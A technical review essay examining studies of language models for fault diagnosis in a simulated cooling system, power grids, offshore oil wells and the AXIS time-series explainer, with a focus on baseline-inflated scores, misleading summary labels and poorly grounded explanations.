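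## Raw readings against summary statistics in a simulated cooling system

Giving a language model summary statistics instead of raw readings should spare it much of the counting and arithmetic. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Hitachi America's research laboratory in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* and concluded that language models work best with summary statistics. Their detection scores are weak evidence, because a system that ignored the data could have got the same ones. Two experiments on power grids provide stronger evidence for the conclusion.

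### The simulator and its faults

Lee and colleagues wrote a simulator of a commercial heating and cooling system with nine sensors. They measure the outdoor, indoor, supply-air and return-air temperatures, compressor power, cooling output, airflow, and the pressure of the refrigerant as it enters the compressor (suction) and leaves it (discharge). The indoor temperature changes from one hour to the next by

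$$\Delta T = \alpha\,(T_{\text{out}} - T) - \beta\,Q$$

Here $T$ is the current indoor temperature, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it drifts towards the outdoor temperature $T_{\text{out}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the cooling output $Q$ lowers it. The outdoor temperature follows a daily cycle with some noise, and the compressor draws power only while the system is cooling.

The simulator can produce three faults. Each one starts suddenly, grows steadily or levels off, and several can overlap.

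| Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|
| Refrigerant leak | Cooling output −50%, suction pressure −30%, compressor power +20%, supply air +3.0 °C |
| Compressor fault | Compressor power −70%, cooling output −90%, suction pressure +20%, discharge pressure −50% |
| Blocked filter | Airflow −40%, return air +2.0 °C, compressor power +15% |

The main dataset covers ten days of hourly readings. For each hour, the model received a window of recent data and had to say whether the latest hour was anomalous and explain its answer. A raw table of 36 hours contains 324 readings. The descriptive statistics reduce this to 72 items, eight per sensor: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, median, 25th and 75th percentiles, and the direction of the trend. These items describe the whole window, although the question was about its last hour. Some prompts also included data from normal operation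 for reference. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, from 2025.

Tests in working buildings are still scarce. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies and judged none ready for industry use. None of the fault-detection studies had reached even a pilot installation.

### The always-yes score

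The next table gives GPT-4.1-nano's detection scores, with ranges where several settings used the same input. The last row gives the calculated scores of a system that answers "anomaly" every time on data where 73% of the hours are faulty.

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Statistics and raw data | 0.72–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.66–0.71 |
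| Raw data only | 0.72–0.75 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Simple statistical rule, no language model | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Always "anomaly" | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Statistics gave the best F1 of the three inputs, and Lee and colleagues took this as evidence that summaries help. But the scores with statistics are almost identical to those of always answering "anomaly". A system that flags every hour misses no faults, so its recall is 1, and its precision and accuracy both equal the base rate $p$. Its F1 is therefore

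$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{2(0.73)}{1.73} = 0.84$$

The rule did no better, and its score of 0.85 is what a system that always answers "anomaly" would get at a base rate of 0.732, which also rounds to 0.73. The rule flagged a window if any sensor left its normal range, shifted suddenly or varied more than it did in the normal data. For any one sensor, a healthy window might vary more than the normal data about half the time. If the nine sensors were independent, the variability test alone would then flag all but about one in 512 healthy windows.

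Lee and colleagues preferred F1 to accuracy because accuracy can be inflated when one class is much more common. F1 penalizes a system that never reports a rare fault, but most hours here are faulty, so a system can score well on F1 by always reporting a fault. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by calling every case positive.

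By a rough estimate from the published figures, GPT-4.1-nano recognised at most about 3% of the normal hours when given statistics, and between a fifth and a quarter when given a raw table and raw reference data. The second setting missed 16% of the faulty hours and had one of the two lowest F1 scores, but it told faulty hours from normal ones slightly better than the top-ranked settings did. This difference may be chance, because there were only about 55 normal hours.

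The same calculation explains the results on window length. Lee and colleagues found that a 36-hour window worked best and that the larger model did slightly but consistently better.

| Window | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4.1-nano, F1 | Estimated base rate | Always "anomaly", F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 36 hours | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 48 hours | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

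GPT-4o's F1 score matches the score from always answering yes at every window length. The share of anomalous hours probably changes because a longer window leaves fewer hours to judge. With 24 hours of history, about 216 of the 240 hours remain, and 69% of them, or about 149, are anomalous. With 36 hours, about 204 remain, and 73% of them, again about 149, are anomalous. The 12 hours that drop out were probably all normal, so dropping them raises F1 without any improvement in detection.

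### The comparison on balanced data

In *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Smart Grids*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2025) used a simulated electricity network with 118 connection points and 255 measurements per snapshot. They created anomalies by changing three readings by 15%. Half of the test snapshots were anomalous, so always answering "anomaly" would score 0.67. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from 2025, to flag a snapshot if any reading was at least three standard deviations from its normal mean. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on a network with 14 connection points and 68 measurements.

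| Given for each sensor | F1, 118 points | F1, 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Raw value, normal mean, standard deviation | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| All of these and the z-score | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| z-score only | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Always "anomaly" | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The raw values did poorly partly because one snapshot doesn't show how far a reading is from its usual mean. The second and fourth rows make a fairer comparison. The mean, the standard deviation and the value are enough to apply the rule, but the model has to do 255 subtractions and divisions. When code did that arithmetic and the prompt contained only the results, accuracy on the larger network rose from 56.8% to 71.8%. Giving the z-scores alongside the other numbers helped much less, so the extra numbers seem to have reduced accuracy.

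These tests support the Hitachi conclusion that summaries help, at least for a small model applying a stated rule. They also call into question whether a language model should make the decision, since once the z-scores are computed, the rule only requires checking for a value of 3 or more. A program that did this scored 0.90 on the larger network and raised false alarms on 22% of normal snapshots, compared with about 56% for the language model.

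A z-score suits these anomalies because the rule applies to single readings. Other faults need more detailed computed metrics, and some have a shape over time that a short list of statistics can't preserve.

### One model or three specialists

Lee and colleagues also asked models which faults were present, using either a single model to judge all three faults or three specialised models to judge one each. Every prompt in this test contained both the raw data and the statistics, so this test does not compare the two inputs.

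| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three specialists | 0.46–0.48 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.59 | 0.55–0.56 |
| GPT-4o, one model | 0.47–0.49 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.67–0.69 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, three specialists | 0.28–0.29 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.28–0.29 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, one model | 0.33–0.37 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

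Lee and colleagues concluded that specialists classify faults better than a single model. The rule found no faults and still had an accuracy of 0.71, so each fault was present about 29% of the time on average. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 0.45. The GPT-4.1-nano specialists scored slightly lower, so their apparent advantage over the single model comes from outputting "yes" nearly every time.

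GPT-4o did use the data, since both the single model and the specialists scored above 0.45. Compared with the single model, the specialists gained at most 0.03 in F1 and lost more than 0.10 in accuracy. They reported roughly 60% of absent faults as present, against about a third for the single model. An operator reading their explanations would therefore see many more descriptions of faults that do not exist.

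The task was easier than a real diagnosis in one respect, because the prompt listed the direction in which each fault moves each sensor's reading, and the list matches the simulator's equations exactly. An engineer with a real machine has no such list of guaranteed effects.

The rule's complete failure may come from its design. Suppose the system cools at full output for a quarter of the hours and is idle otherwise. Its cooling output then has a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 43% of full output. The rules for leaks and compressor faults both require cooling output to fall one standard deviation below the mean, which would be −18%, so no fault could meet that condition. A better rule would compare cooling hours only with other cooling hours.

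Lee and colleagues noted that they had not tested models built for explicit reasoning. Li and Zhao (2026), in *S2S-FDD*, gave models with and without explicit reasoning written descriptions of how sensors in an oil, water and air pipeline facility departed from normal. The reasoning models diagnosed 54% to 77% of the cases correctly, and the others 23% to 31%, but there were only 13 cases, so each one accounts for almost eight percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model, correctly diagnosed all three air line blockages and got the other ten cases wrong, the same result as answering "air line blockage" every time.

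Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, ran a larger test with recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Seven models read numerical summaries of 52 variables from a simulated chemical plant and chose among six conditions. Each condition occurred equally often, so giving the same answer every time would score 16.7%. The models averaged 64.7%, and one matched the 83.3% scored by logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. Neither Kim nor Li and Zhao tested the same models on raw readings, so their results show that models can diagnose faults from summaries but do not show how much the summaries helped.

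### An airflow of 1000

A detection score is weak evidence of the explanations' quality, but Lee and colleagues also published two of them in full. One, which accompanies a false alarm, reports a spike in airflow to 1000, "well above the 75th percentile (319.44) and the maximum of previous data (1000)". It adds that compressor power (4.43) and cooling output (9.29) are above their medians, and attributes the anomaly to "a sensor malfunction or an operational fault".

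The numbers look correctly copied, but the comparison between them is false because 1000 is not above 1000. The airflow had reached the same value before, which is a reason to think it is normal. A program that only checked whether each number occurs in the input would accept the sentence.

The other comparisons are true but prove little, because about a quarter of all readings lie above the 75th percentile and about half lie above the median. If a system cools for less than a quarter of the time, its readings can exceed both values whenever it switches on.

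The explanation lacks the operating context. Lee and colleagues point out that an expert would expect high airflow at times of heavy demand, such as a hot summer afternoon. In their simulator, compressor power and cooling output rise together whenever cooling starts, so a healthy system produces the "concurrent spikes" that the model cited as further support. The spikes are also evidence against a broken airflow sensor, which would not raise the compressor's power. The only simulated fault that affects airflow is a blocked filter, which lowers it. If the prompt had stated that the system was cooling and that airflow was also 1000 in earlier cooling hours, the same reading would have pointed to normal operation.

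The second published explanation reaches the right verdict for poor reasons. It cites a rise in outdoor temperature to 21.98 °C, which no simulated fault can cause. It describes an airflow of 200 as typical of an idle system and then lists low airflow as a sign of trouble. This answer counts as a success in the test because a fault was present. At a base rate of 73%, many explanations will accompany verdicts that are correct by luck.

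*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) measured the effect of another kind of context. Language models that could run code had to work out which physical property of a simulated mechanical system had changed, such as the gravity acting on a bouncing ball. Removing the description of the system and the names of its measurements and possible causes lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on noisy data by 20 to 32 percentage points. The Hitachi prompts included the sensor names and fault descriptions but left out the expected behaviour at different levels of demand. The TraceBench result does not show how much adding that information would help.

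### Repeated feedback

An operator might try to correct such false alarms by telling the model about them. Lee and colleagues simulated 20 days in which a filter repeatedly became blocked, for no more than a day at a time, with a long fault-free period towards the end. After each cycle, they added the model's predictions and the correct answers to the next prompt. The model's weights did not change, so it could learn only from these examples.

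Most configurations did not improve. Accuracy fell over the first few cycles and was close to zero in the fault-free period, because the models kept predicting faults even after feedback marked those predictions wrong. Lee and colleagues describe the decline as growing confusion, but a simpler explanation is possible. A system that always predicts a fault has an accuracy equal to the share of faulty hours in each cycle, which is zero when there are no faults. Accuracy could therefore fall without any change in the model's behaviour.

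By contrast, GPT-4o with raw data alone recovered to 100% accuracy during the fault-free period but then missed the final fault. It may have switched from repeating "fault" to repeating "normal" as the examples in its prompt changed. Lee and colleagues likewise suspect that it matched patterns in past inputs rather than learning to recognise the fault.

Labelled examples have had mixed effects elsewhere. In the 118-point electricity network, five examples reduced GPT-OSS-20B's false alarms and raised its F1 from 0.78 to 0.82, but the model also missed more anomalies. In the tests by Bendinelli and colleagues, agents given the system description did slightly better without labelled examples, by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

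## An oil-well assistant that reviews a classifier's labels

A conventional classifier can name the fault, and a language model can then explain or dispute that label. Lopes and colleagues, whose z-score formula the pump example uses, built such an assistant for offshore oil wells. Their earlier software finds where an event starts and ends, assigns it to a known fault type, and marks it as new if it lies far from every known type. It outputs labels and distances but doesn't explain them.

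The assistant runs on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Alibaba (2026) released in February. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists the hosted version at 147 on Epoch's capability index, where the best model has 173. The model receives computed metrics, written profiles of known faults and, in one of the three studies, a proposed label. It never receives the raw series. It returns a ranked list of faults with a written justification for each.

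### The wells and their sensors

The tests use 3W, a public dataset from the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,119 recordings from 42 real wells, 1,089 simulated recordings and 20 that experts drew by hand. Each recording has one row per second and shows either normal operation or one of nine kinds of trouble.

The assistant uses four of the dataset's 27 variables: pressure and temperature at both a gauge deep in the well and the "Christmas tree", the assembly of valves on the seabed. A safety valve sits between the gauge and the tree. It closes whenever its control system fails, so that an accident at the surface cannot leave the well open. Vargas, Munaro and colleagues explained in *A realistic and public dataset with rare undesirable real events* (2019) that the valve sometimes closes when nothing is wrong, often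 without any indication on the surface. The closed valve blocks the oil, so pressure rises at the downhole gauge and falls at the tree.

### Thirteen metrics for each sensor

Lopes and colleagues rescale each sensor's readings to run from 0 to 1, smooth them and fill the gaps. They then compare the baseline window with the event window.

| Metric | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Baseline mean | Average before the event |
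| Event mean | Average during the event |
| Mean change | Event mean minus baseline mean |
| Percentage change | Mean change relative to the baseline mean |
| z-score | Size of the mean change in baseline standard deviations |
| Slope | Steepness of a straight line fitted to the event window |
| Event range | Highest minus lowest reading during the event |
| Noise ratio | Standard deviation during the event divided by that of the baseline |
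| Oscillation ratio | How often the readings switch between rising and falling |
| Direction | "Increase" or "decrease" if the mean moved by more than half a baseline standard deviation, otherwise "stable" |
| Magnitude | "Small" if z is below 1, "moderate" if below 3, otherwise "large" |
| Rate | "Sudden" if the slope exceeds 0.01 per reading, "fast" if it exceeds 0.002, otherwise "gradual" |
| Behaviour | A combined label such as "step_change" or "sharp_rise" |

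Two more items record whether the two pressures moved in the same direction and which sensor changed most. The model therefore reads 54 items, whereas an hour-long event produces 14,400 raw readings.

These labels can mislead a reader who takes them in their everyday sense. "Large" means large compared with the baseline's scatter, and the formula allows a standard deviation as small as one millionth of the sensor's range. If the baseline is perfectly flat, a change of three millionths of that range is therefore "large". Flat baselines are likely in simulated recordings, which contain no noise. Smoothing real readings also reduces their scatter, which raises the z-score of the same change.

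"Gradual" is even less reliable. Suppose a reading jumps once by a height $h$, after a fraction $f$ of an event window with $N$ readings. The fitted line then has a slope of about

$$\frac{6hf(1-f)}{N} \le \frac{1.5h}{N}$$

No jump can be higher than 1 on the rescaled axis, so the slope stays below 0.002 in any window of more than 750 readings, or twelve and a half minutes at one reading per second. A pressure that jumps across its full range in one second and then stays there would count as "gradual" in every longer window. Longer windows are plausible for this valve. In *Fault detection and classification in oil wells and production/service lines*, Marins, Barros and colleagues (2021) trained a conventional classifier on the 3W data, and the transition after a spurious closure lasted 4,330 seconds on average in their test recordings. An assistant could therefore report its record correctly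 by writing "the pressure rose gradually" even though the valve had shut suddenly.

Percentages have a similar problem because they refer to rescaled values. Lopes and colleagues report seabed temperature spikes of 246% in one fault type. If a recording's temperatures ranged from 20 to 70 °C, a rise from 30 to 54.6 °C would take the rescaled value from 0.20 to 0.692, an increase of 246%, but the increase in Celsius would be 82%. The record contains no degrees or units of pressure, so the model cannot convert the percentage for the operator.

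### The profile of a spurious valve closure

For each fault type, Lopes and colleagues removed outliers, averaged the metrics over many recordings, and added text about causes, risks and prevention. The table below shows the typical changes in the profile for a spurious valve closure, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Sensor | Direction | Typical mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Downhole pressure | Increase | +0.903 |
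| Seabed pressure | Decrease | −0.729 |
| Downhole temperature | Decrease | −0.414 |
| Seabed temperature | Decrease | −0.835 |

The profile also describes the two pressures diverging and lists control-line failure and hydraulic leaks as causes. The divergence fits the physics of a closed valve between two gauges, which makes it a good basis for an explanation.

The profile and the event metrics use different definitions for the same words. In the profile, "large" means more than 20%, and "gradual" means longer than 60 seconds. If "large" appears in both places, a model may report a match between two different measurements.

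Lopes and colleagues probably tested the model only on closures that had also been used to build the profile it consulted. The profile summarises 38 recordings, and the dataset contains only 38 recordings of this fault.

### Naming the fault without a label

In the first study, the model had to choose among all nine fault types using only the metrics and profiles.

| Fault | What happens | Segments | Correct first choice | Correct in top three |
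|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt rise in water and sediment | The well suddenly produces more of both | 15 | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| Spurious valve closure | The downhole safety valve shuts without need | 22 | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| Severe slugging | Liquid repeatedly blocks the gas and then surges | 32 | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| Flow instability | Readings fluctuate without a regular period | 27 | 18.5% | 37.0% |
| Rapid productivity loss | The well's output drops | 15 | 26.7% | 66.7% |
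| Quick choke restriction | The platform's flow-control valve narrows fast | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Choke scaling | Mineral deposits build up in that valve | 36 | 38.9% | 83.3% |
| Production-line hydrate | Ice-like crystals block the line carrying oil | 15 | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Service-line hydrate | The same crystals block the service line | 14 | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| All | | 191 | 35.1% | 63.9% |

A fixed list of choke scaling, severe slugging and flow instability would have included the right fault in 49.7% of cases, because those three account for 95 of the 191 segments. When all nine fault types count equally, the model's top-three score is 62.6%, compared with 33.3% for any fixed list of three. The model was clearly using the metrics, but its first choice was wrong in almost two out of three cases.

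Lopes and colleagues say flow instability and productivity loss scored low because they are symptoms of other faults. This does not explain why the first choice was also usually wrong for severe slugging and the hydrates.

Conventional classifiers have done well with similar inputs. Marins and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on nine summary statistics per sensor, and it classified 94% of the test windows correctly. Turan and Jäschke fitted a single decision tree to seven of the fault types, and it reached an F1 of 85% on real events. These scores are not directly comparable with the language model's because the tests used different sensors, fault types and recordings. But Lopes and colleagues say their own upstream software classifies better than the language model, and they present the model only as a companion to it.

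A companion assistant could still be useful because a classifier can make serious errors despite good average scores. The random forest's only training examples of production-line hydrates were simulated, and it recognised none of the windows from real ones.

### Reviewing a proposed label

The second study tests whether the model can catch such errors. Instead of using their classifier's actual output, Lopes and colleagues gave the model the true label in 149 cases and a randomly chosen wrong one in 38. They asked it to mark each label as valid or invalid.

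| Proposed label | Marked valid | Marked invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| Wrong | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Total | 110 | 77 | 187 |

When the assistant marked a label "valid", the label was correct in 100 of 110 cases, a precision of 0.91. Accepting every label without looking at the well would have been right 79.7% of the time, because 149 of the 187 labels were correct to begin with. The assistant's precision is 11 percentage points higher than that baseline.

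The model's "invalid" marks were right in only 28 of 77 cases, or 36%. An operator who discarded every label marked invalid would lose 49 correct labels while removing 28 wrong ones. Across both marks, the model judged 128 labels correctly, 21 fewer than a reviewer who accepted every label would have.

These figures also depend on how often the upstream classifier is right, just as a detector's precision depends on how common faults are. The model marked 67.1% of the correct labels and 26.3% of the wrong ones as valid. The next table applies the base-rate formula for precision to both marks, assuming these rates stay the same.

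| Upstream labels that are correct | "Valid" mark is right | "Invalid" mark is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 11% |
| 80%, as in the study | 91% | 36% |
| 50% | 72% | 69% |

With a very good classifier, nearly nine in ten objections would be mistaken, and operators would have reason to ignore them. The objections become useful if the classifier is wrong half the time, but the precision of "valid" then falls from 0.91 to about 0.72. The 0.72 is a rough estimate because it is based on only 38 wrong labels. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels that the model accepts is 15% to 42%, which puts the precision between about 0.62 and 0.82.

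A classifier's real mistakes may also be harder to catch than wrong labels chosen at random, although Lopes and colleagues call the random choice conservative. Classifiers tend to confuse faults that resemble each other. The random forest, for example, mistook hydrates for severe slugging, which hydrates often cause. Separating two faults that produce nearly the same readings is harder than rejecting "choke scaling" as the label for a closed safety valve.

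The proposed label also seems to have influenced the model's ranking. The 149 segments with correct labels are probably the same ones used in the first study, which had the same number of segments for each of the seven fault types involved. The model ranked the correct fault first for 58 of them without a label and for 100 with the correct label in the prompt. A shorter list of candidate faults could explain some of the increase, but an operator should not count the model's agreement as an independent second opinion.

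Models can also rely too little on a classifier. In Kim's chemical-plant tests, giving the seven models the logistic-regression classifier's prediction raised their average accuracy from 64.7% to 77.4%, still below the classifier's own 83.3%. In 295 cases, the classifier was right and a model's unaided answer was wrong. The model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. The models abandoned a correct answer in only 15 of the 99 cases where the classifier was wrong.

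Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. Opus 5.5 kept all its own correct answers and accepted none of the classifier's corrections. Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Instructing the models to weigh the two sources did not help, and average accuracy with that instruction was 76.1%. Kim concludes that developers should compare a combined system with its better component, as well as with the language model alone. For the oil wells, the better component is the classifier, so the baseline is accepting all its labels.

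### Faults without a profile

Wells also develop faults that nobody has profiled. To imitate this, Lopes and colleagues hid the profiles of two fault types at a time, and in a separate test hid the service-line hydrate profile, to see whether the model would label the hidden fault as new. The model did so in 548 of 611 cases (89.7%). They then looked for a common name among the names it had generated for each fault.

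| Hidden fault | Called new | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt rise in water and sediment | 51 of 72 | Wellhead Thermal-Pressure Surge |
| Spurious valve closure | 99 of 99 | Downhole Isolation Event with Wellhead Depressurization |
| Severe slugging | 103 of 123 | Production Rate Surge with Cyclic Pressure Decline |
| Quick choke restriction | 67 of 70 | Downhole Telemetry Loss with Dual Pressure Surge |
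| Choke scaling | 166 of 175 | Downhole Telemetry Loss with Wellhead Pressure Buildup |
| Production-line hydrate | 56 of 61 | Flow Restriction with Thermal Cooling and Telemetry Loss |
| Service-line hydrate | 6 of 11 | None |

Every case in this study was a hidden fault, so a program that always answered "new" would have scored 100%. The study does not measure how often the model calls a fault new when its profile is available, which is also needed to judge the 89.7%.

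The 611 cases are not separate events either. Six fault types form 15 pairs, and each type belongs to five of them, so most recordings probably appear about five times. The 99 valve closures must include repeats because the dataset has only 38. Lopes and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 96.3% to 100% for the closures, but with 38 distinct recordings the lower end would be 90.8%.

Some names describe the event well. "Downhole isolation" with falling pressure at the wellhead fairly describes a closed safety valve, and the model produced it without having that fault's profile. The name for severe slugging is less sound because it mentions a surge in production rate, and the record has no flow measurement. The researchers assembled the name for the rise in water and sediment from the most frequent words in the model's 51 names, which were all different.

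### Gauges that stop reporting

Three of the common names include the words "telemetry loss", and Lopes and colleagues found the same theme in the model's descriptions of a fourth fault, the spurious valve closure. They explain that downhole gauges in the 3W data often go missing or read zero just as an event begins. The 89.7% therefore reflects recognition of missing data as well as of unfamiliar faults.

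A gap in the data can look like a physical change, or hide one, depending on how software fills it. Lopes and colleagues fill gaps with the last available reading. If a gap comes at the start, they use the first later reading, and if there are no readings at all, they write zero. Suppose a downhole gauge's rescaled readings have a baseline mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The gauge stops reporting, and the true pressure then rises to 0.95.

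| What enters the calculation | Baseline mean | Event mean | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true pressure | 0.60 | 0.95 | Large increase |
| The last reading, repeated | 0.60 | 0.60 | Stable |
| Zeros from the start of the event | 0.60 | 0.00 | Large decrease |
| Zeros throughout, from a gauge that never reported | 0.00 | 0.00 | Stable |

The third row would occur if software filled the event window separately, or if the gauge itself transmitted zeros. A model given that row could write "downhole pressure fell by 100%", and the sentence would pass any check against the record, even though the recorded value fell while the actual pressure rose.

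A second sensor can't independently confirm the fall if it belongs to the same instrument. *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026) reports that downhole pressure and temperature always go missing together in another set of wells, because one gauge measures both. With such a gauge, simultaneous drops to zero would be evidence that one gauge had stopped reporting. The paper also warns that the data alone cannot show whether a gauge failed, the operators shut the well, or the data connection dropped out. JPT's *Machine-Learning and Physics-Based Models Compared in Downhole Pressure Prediction in Deepwater Reservoirs* calls gauge failure within the first few years a key practical challenge.

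Some of the "telemetry loss" in the 3W tests may be data that was never simulated. The name for a quick choke restriction combines lost downhole telemetry with a surge in two pressures. The record has only two pressures, one of them downhole, so if both surged, the downhole pressure was available and the missing channel was probably downhole temperature. The original dataset had eight variables, and downhole temperature was not among them. Vargas and colleagues explain that when Petrobras and its partners added it with 19 others, they left all 20 empty in the existing simulated recordings. Only six of the 221 recordings of this fault are real, so in many of the test cases the model probably described an unsimulated temperature as a failed gauge.

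The same explanation cannot apply to choke scaling, because the dataset has no simulated recordings of it and Lopes and colleagues excluded the hand-drawn ones. The gaps in the remaining recordings therefore come from real wells. They may carry information, since *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) notes that sensor breakdowns and process shutdowns usually do not leave gaps at random. But a gap is evidence about the instrument or the operation of the well and does not give a value for the pressure.

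An evidence record can keep these apart by stating how many real readings each window contains and when the last one arrived, and by giving "no data" instead of a direction when there are too few readings. *DAAF* (2026) studies failures of AI agents rather than machines. On its balanced data, replacing unavailable signals with zeros lowered a detector's score for telling failures from successes from 73.9 to 48.0, where guessing gives 50. Filling the gaps with an average did as well as marking them as missing. But an average would be a poor choice for a written explanation because it would make a gauge that sent no data look stable.

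Li and Zhao instruct their model to check whether critical variables are missing and, if so, to request detailed data from a named sensor. This helps when the summary left the sensor out, but not when the sensor recorded nothing. For the oil wells, Lopes and colleagues recommend grouping new events by their other symptoms before engineers see them. They leave testing on recordings with uninterrupted downhole data to future work.

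### The untested justifications

The assistant's main purpose is to write justifications, and no expert audited them. The three studies score only fault names, validity marks and decisions to call an event new. Even when the fault name is correct, its justification can cite the wrong sensor or misread a metric without changing any of the scores.

Lopes and colleagues also did not run the model without the metrics, without the profiles or with raw readings, so their results cannot show how much each part contributes. They tested no other language model. They ran each segment only once, so we can't tell how often the marks and names would change on a second run. Kim, by contrast, repeated every unaided question to separate the effect of a classifier's label from ordinary variation between runs.

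All three studies also left out the dataset's 594 recordings of normal operation and used only faults. They therefore cannot show whether the assistant would recognise a false alarm or write a convincing justification for one.

Lopes and colleagues warn that the recommended actions and general knowledge in the output "may contain plausible-sounding but incorrect domain claims". The valve profile could lead to such a claim. It lists a hydraulic leak as a possible cause of a spurious closure, so the model can mention a leak whenever the pressures diverge, even though none of the four sensors measures the hydraulic line.

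## Models trained or equipped to examine the signal itself

The oil-well record can describe a sudden pressure jump as "gradual". Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, object to summaries more generally, arguing that a language model given only "variance increased" can do little more than repeat it, which tells an operator almost nothing about what happened. For example, temperatures of 64, 66, 68 and 70 °C have the same mean and standard deviation in any order, so those two statistics cannot distinguish a steady rise from random scatter.

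They also object to giving a model only the readings around an event, because it needs the rest of the series to tell a fault from normal behavior. A V-shaped dip, for example, may be a fault in a flat signal but normal in one that dips every night.

These objections apply to some summaries more than others. The oil-well record includes a slope, which would show the steady rise, and a baseline, which gives some context. Summaries also worked better than raw values in the power-grid tests. Lan and colleagues illustrate their objection with an example but do not test it. None of the systems they compare with AXIS is a language model given a table of statistics.

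Any fixed table leaves something out, and several groups have built systems that examine the signal more directly. Most of their published tests measure how well a system finds anomalies, not how accurately it explains them.

### Three hints for a frozen model

AXIS explains a stretch of readings from one sensor. The user supplies the start and end of the stretch, so AXIS does not have to find the anomaly. An ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters writes the explanation, and its weights stay fixed. The model also receives three added inputs, called hints, with information about the signal and the task.

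The numeric hint gives the readings in the window as text. AXIS expresses each reading in standard deviations from the mean of the whole series, multiplies by 100 and rounds. If the pump's full temperature series had a mean of 61.5 °C and a standard deviation of 2.0 °C, a reading of 67.0 °C would become 275. This avoids decimals but also removes the units, so the model cannot report the temperature.

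The context hint comes from a second neural network that processes the whole series. Lan and colleagues trained this network to fill in hidden readings and flag anomalies. For each time step, it produces a vector, or list of numbers, that reflects both the reading itself and the rest of the series. A small connecting network converts the window's vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. In effect, the language model receives one extra "word" per time step, which carries information from outside the window.

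The task hint is eight more vectors, which are the same for every series and question. Training adjusts these vectors and the connecting network to make the language model more likely to produce a set of reference explanations.

The context hint gives AXIS information that a local window lacks, but the hint is a vector, which an operator cannot read as they could a z-score in an evidence record. If AXIS writes that a dip belongs to a regular cycle, the operator has nothing readable to check that claim against.

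### Reference answers written by language models

To obtain reference explanations, Lan and colleagues generated artificial series and inserted anomalies such as spikes and level shifts, keeping a normal copy of each series. One language model wrote a question about a window of the data, and a stronger one wrote the answer. The second model was given a description of any inserted anomaly and both the normal and altered values. It was therefore explaining an answer it already had, using a normal copy of the same data that would not be available for a real machine.

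This model was prompted not to quote exact values, but all three published sample answers contain some. One lists "five elevated values (2.26, 2.05, 2.05, 2.05, 0.71)" against a baseline of about 0.7. The fifth value is at the baseline, so the reference answer is partly wrong. It would still pass the quality check, which compared the answers with the labels, because its verdict, "anomalous", is correct.

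Gemini 2.5 scored each system's answers from 1 to 5 against the reference answers. The last three rows of the table show AXIS with one hint removed.

| System | Multiple choice | True or false | Open-ended | Accuracy of open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS | 4.19 | 3.65 | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o with a plot | 4.09 | 2.64 | 2.68 | 2.53 |
| Language model with the window's values | 3.78 | 3.32 | 2.84 | 2.78 |
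| Language model with the whole series | 3.13 | 2.88 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| AXIS without the numeric hint | 3.95 | 2.87 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| AXIS without the context hint | 4.09 | 2.44 | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| AXIS without the task hint | 3.82 | 3.25 | 2.33 | 2.13 |

The open-ended questions come closest to what an operator needs. AXIS's accuracy on them averaged 2.87, where a score of 3 means an answer is generally right but contains notable errors. Lan and colleagues describe its overall performance on these questions as comparable to the plainly prompted language model's.

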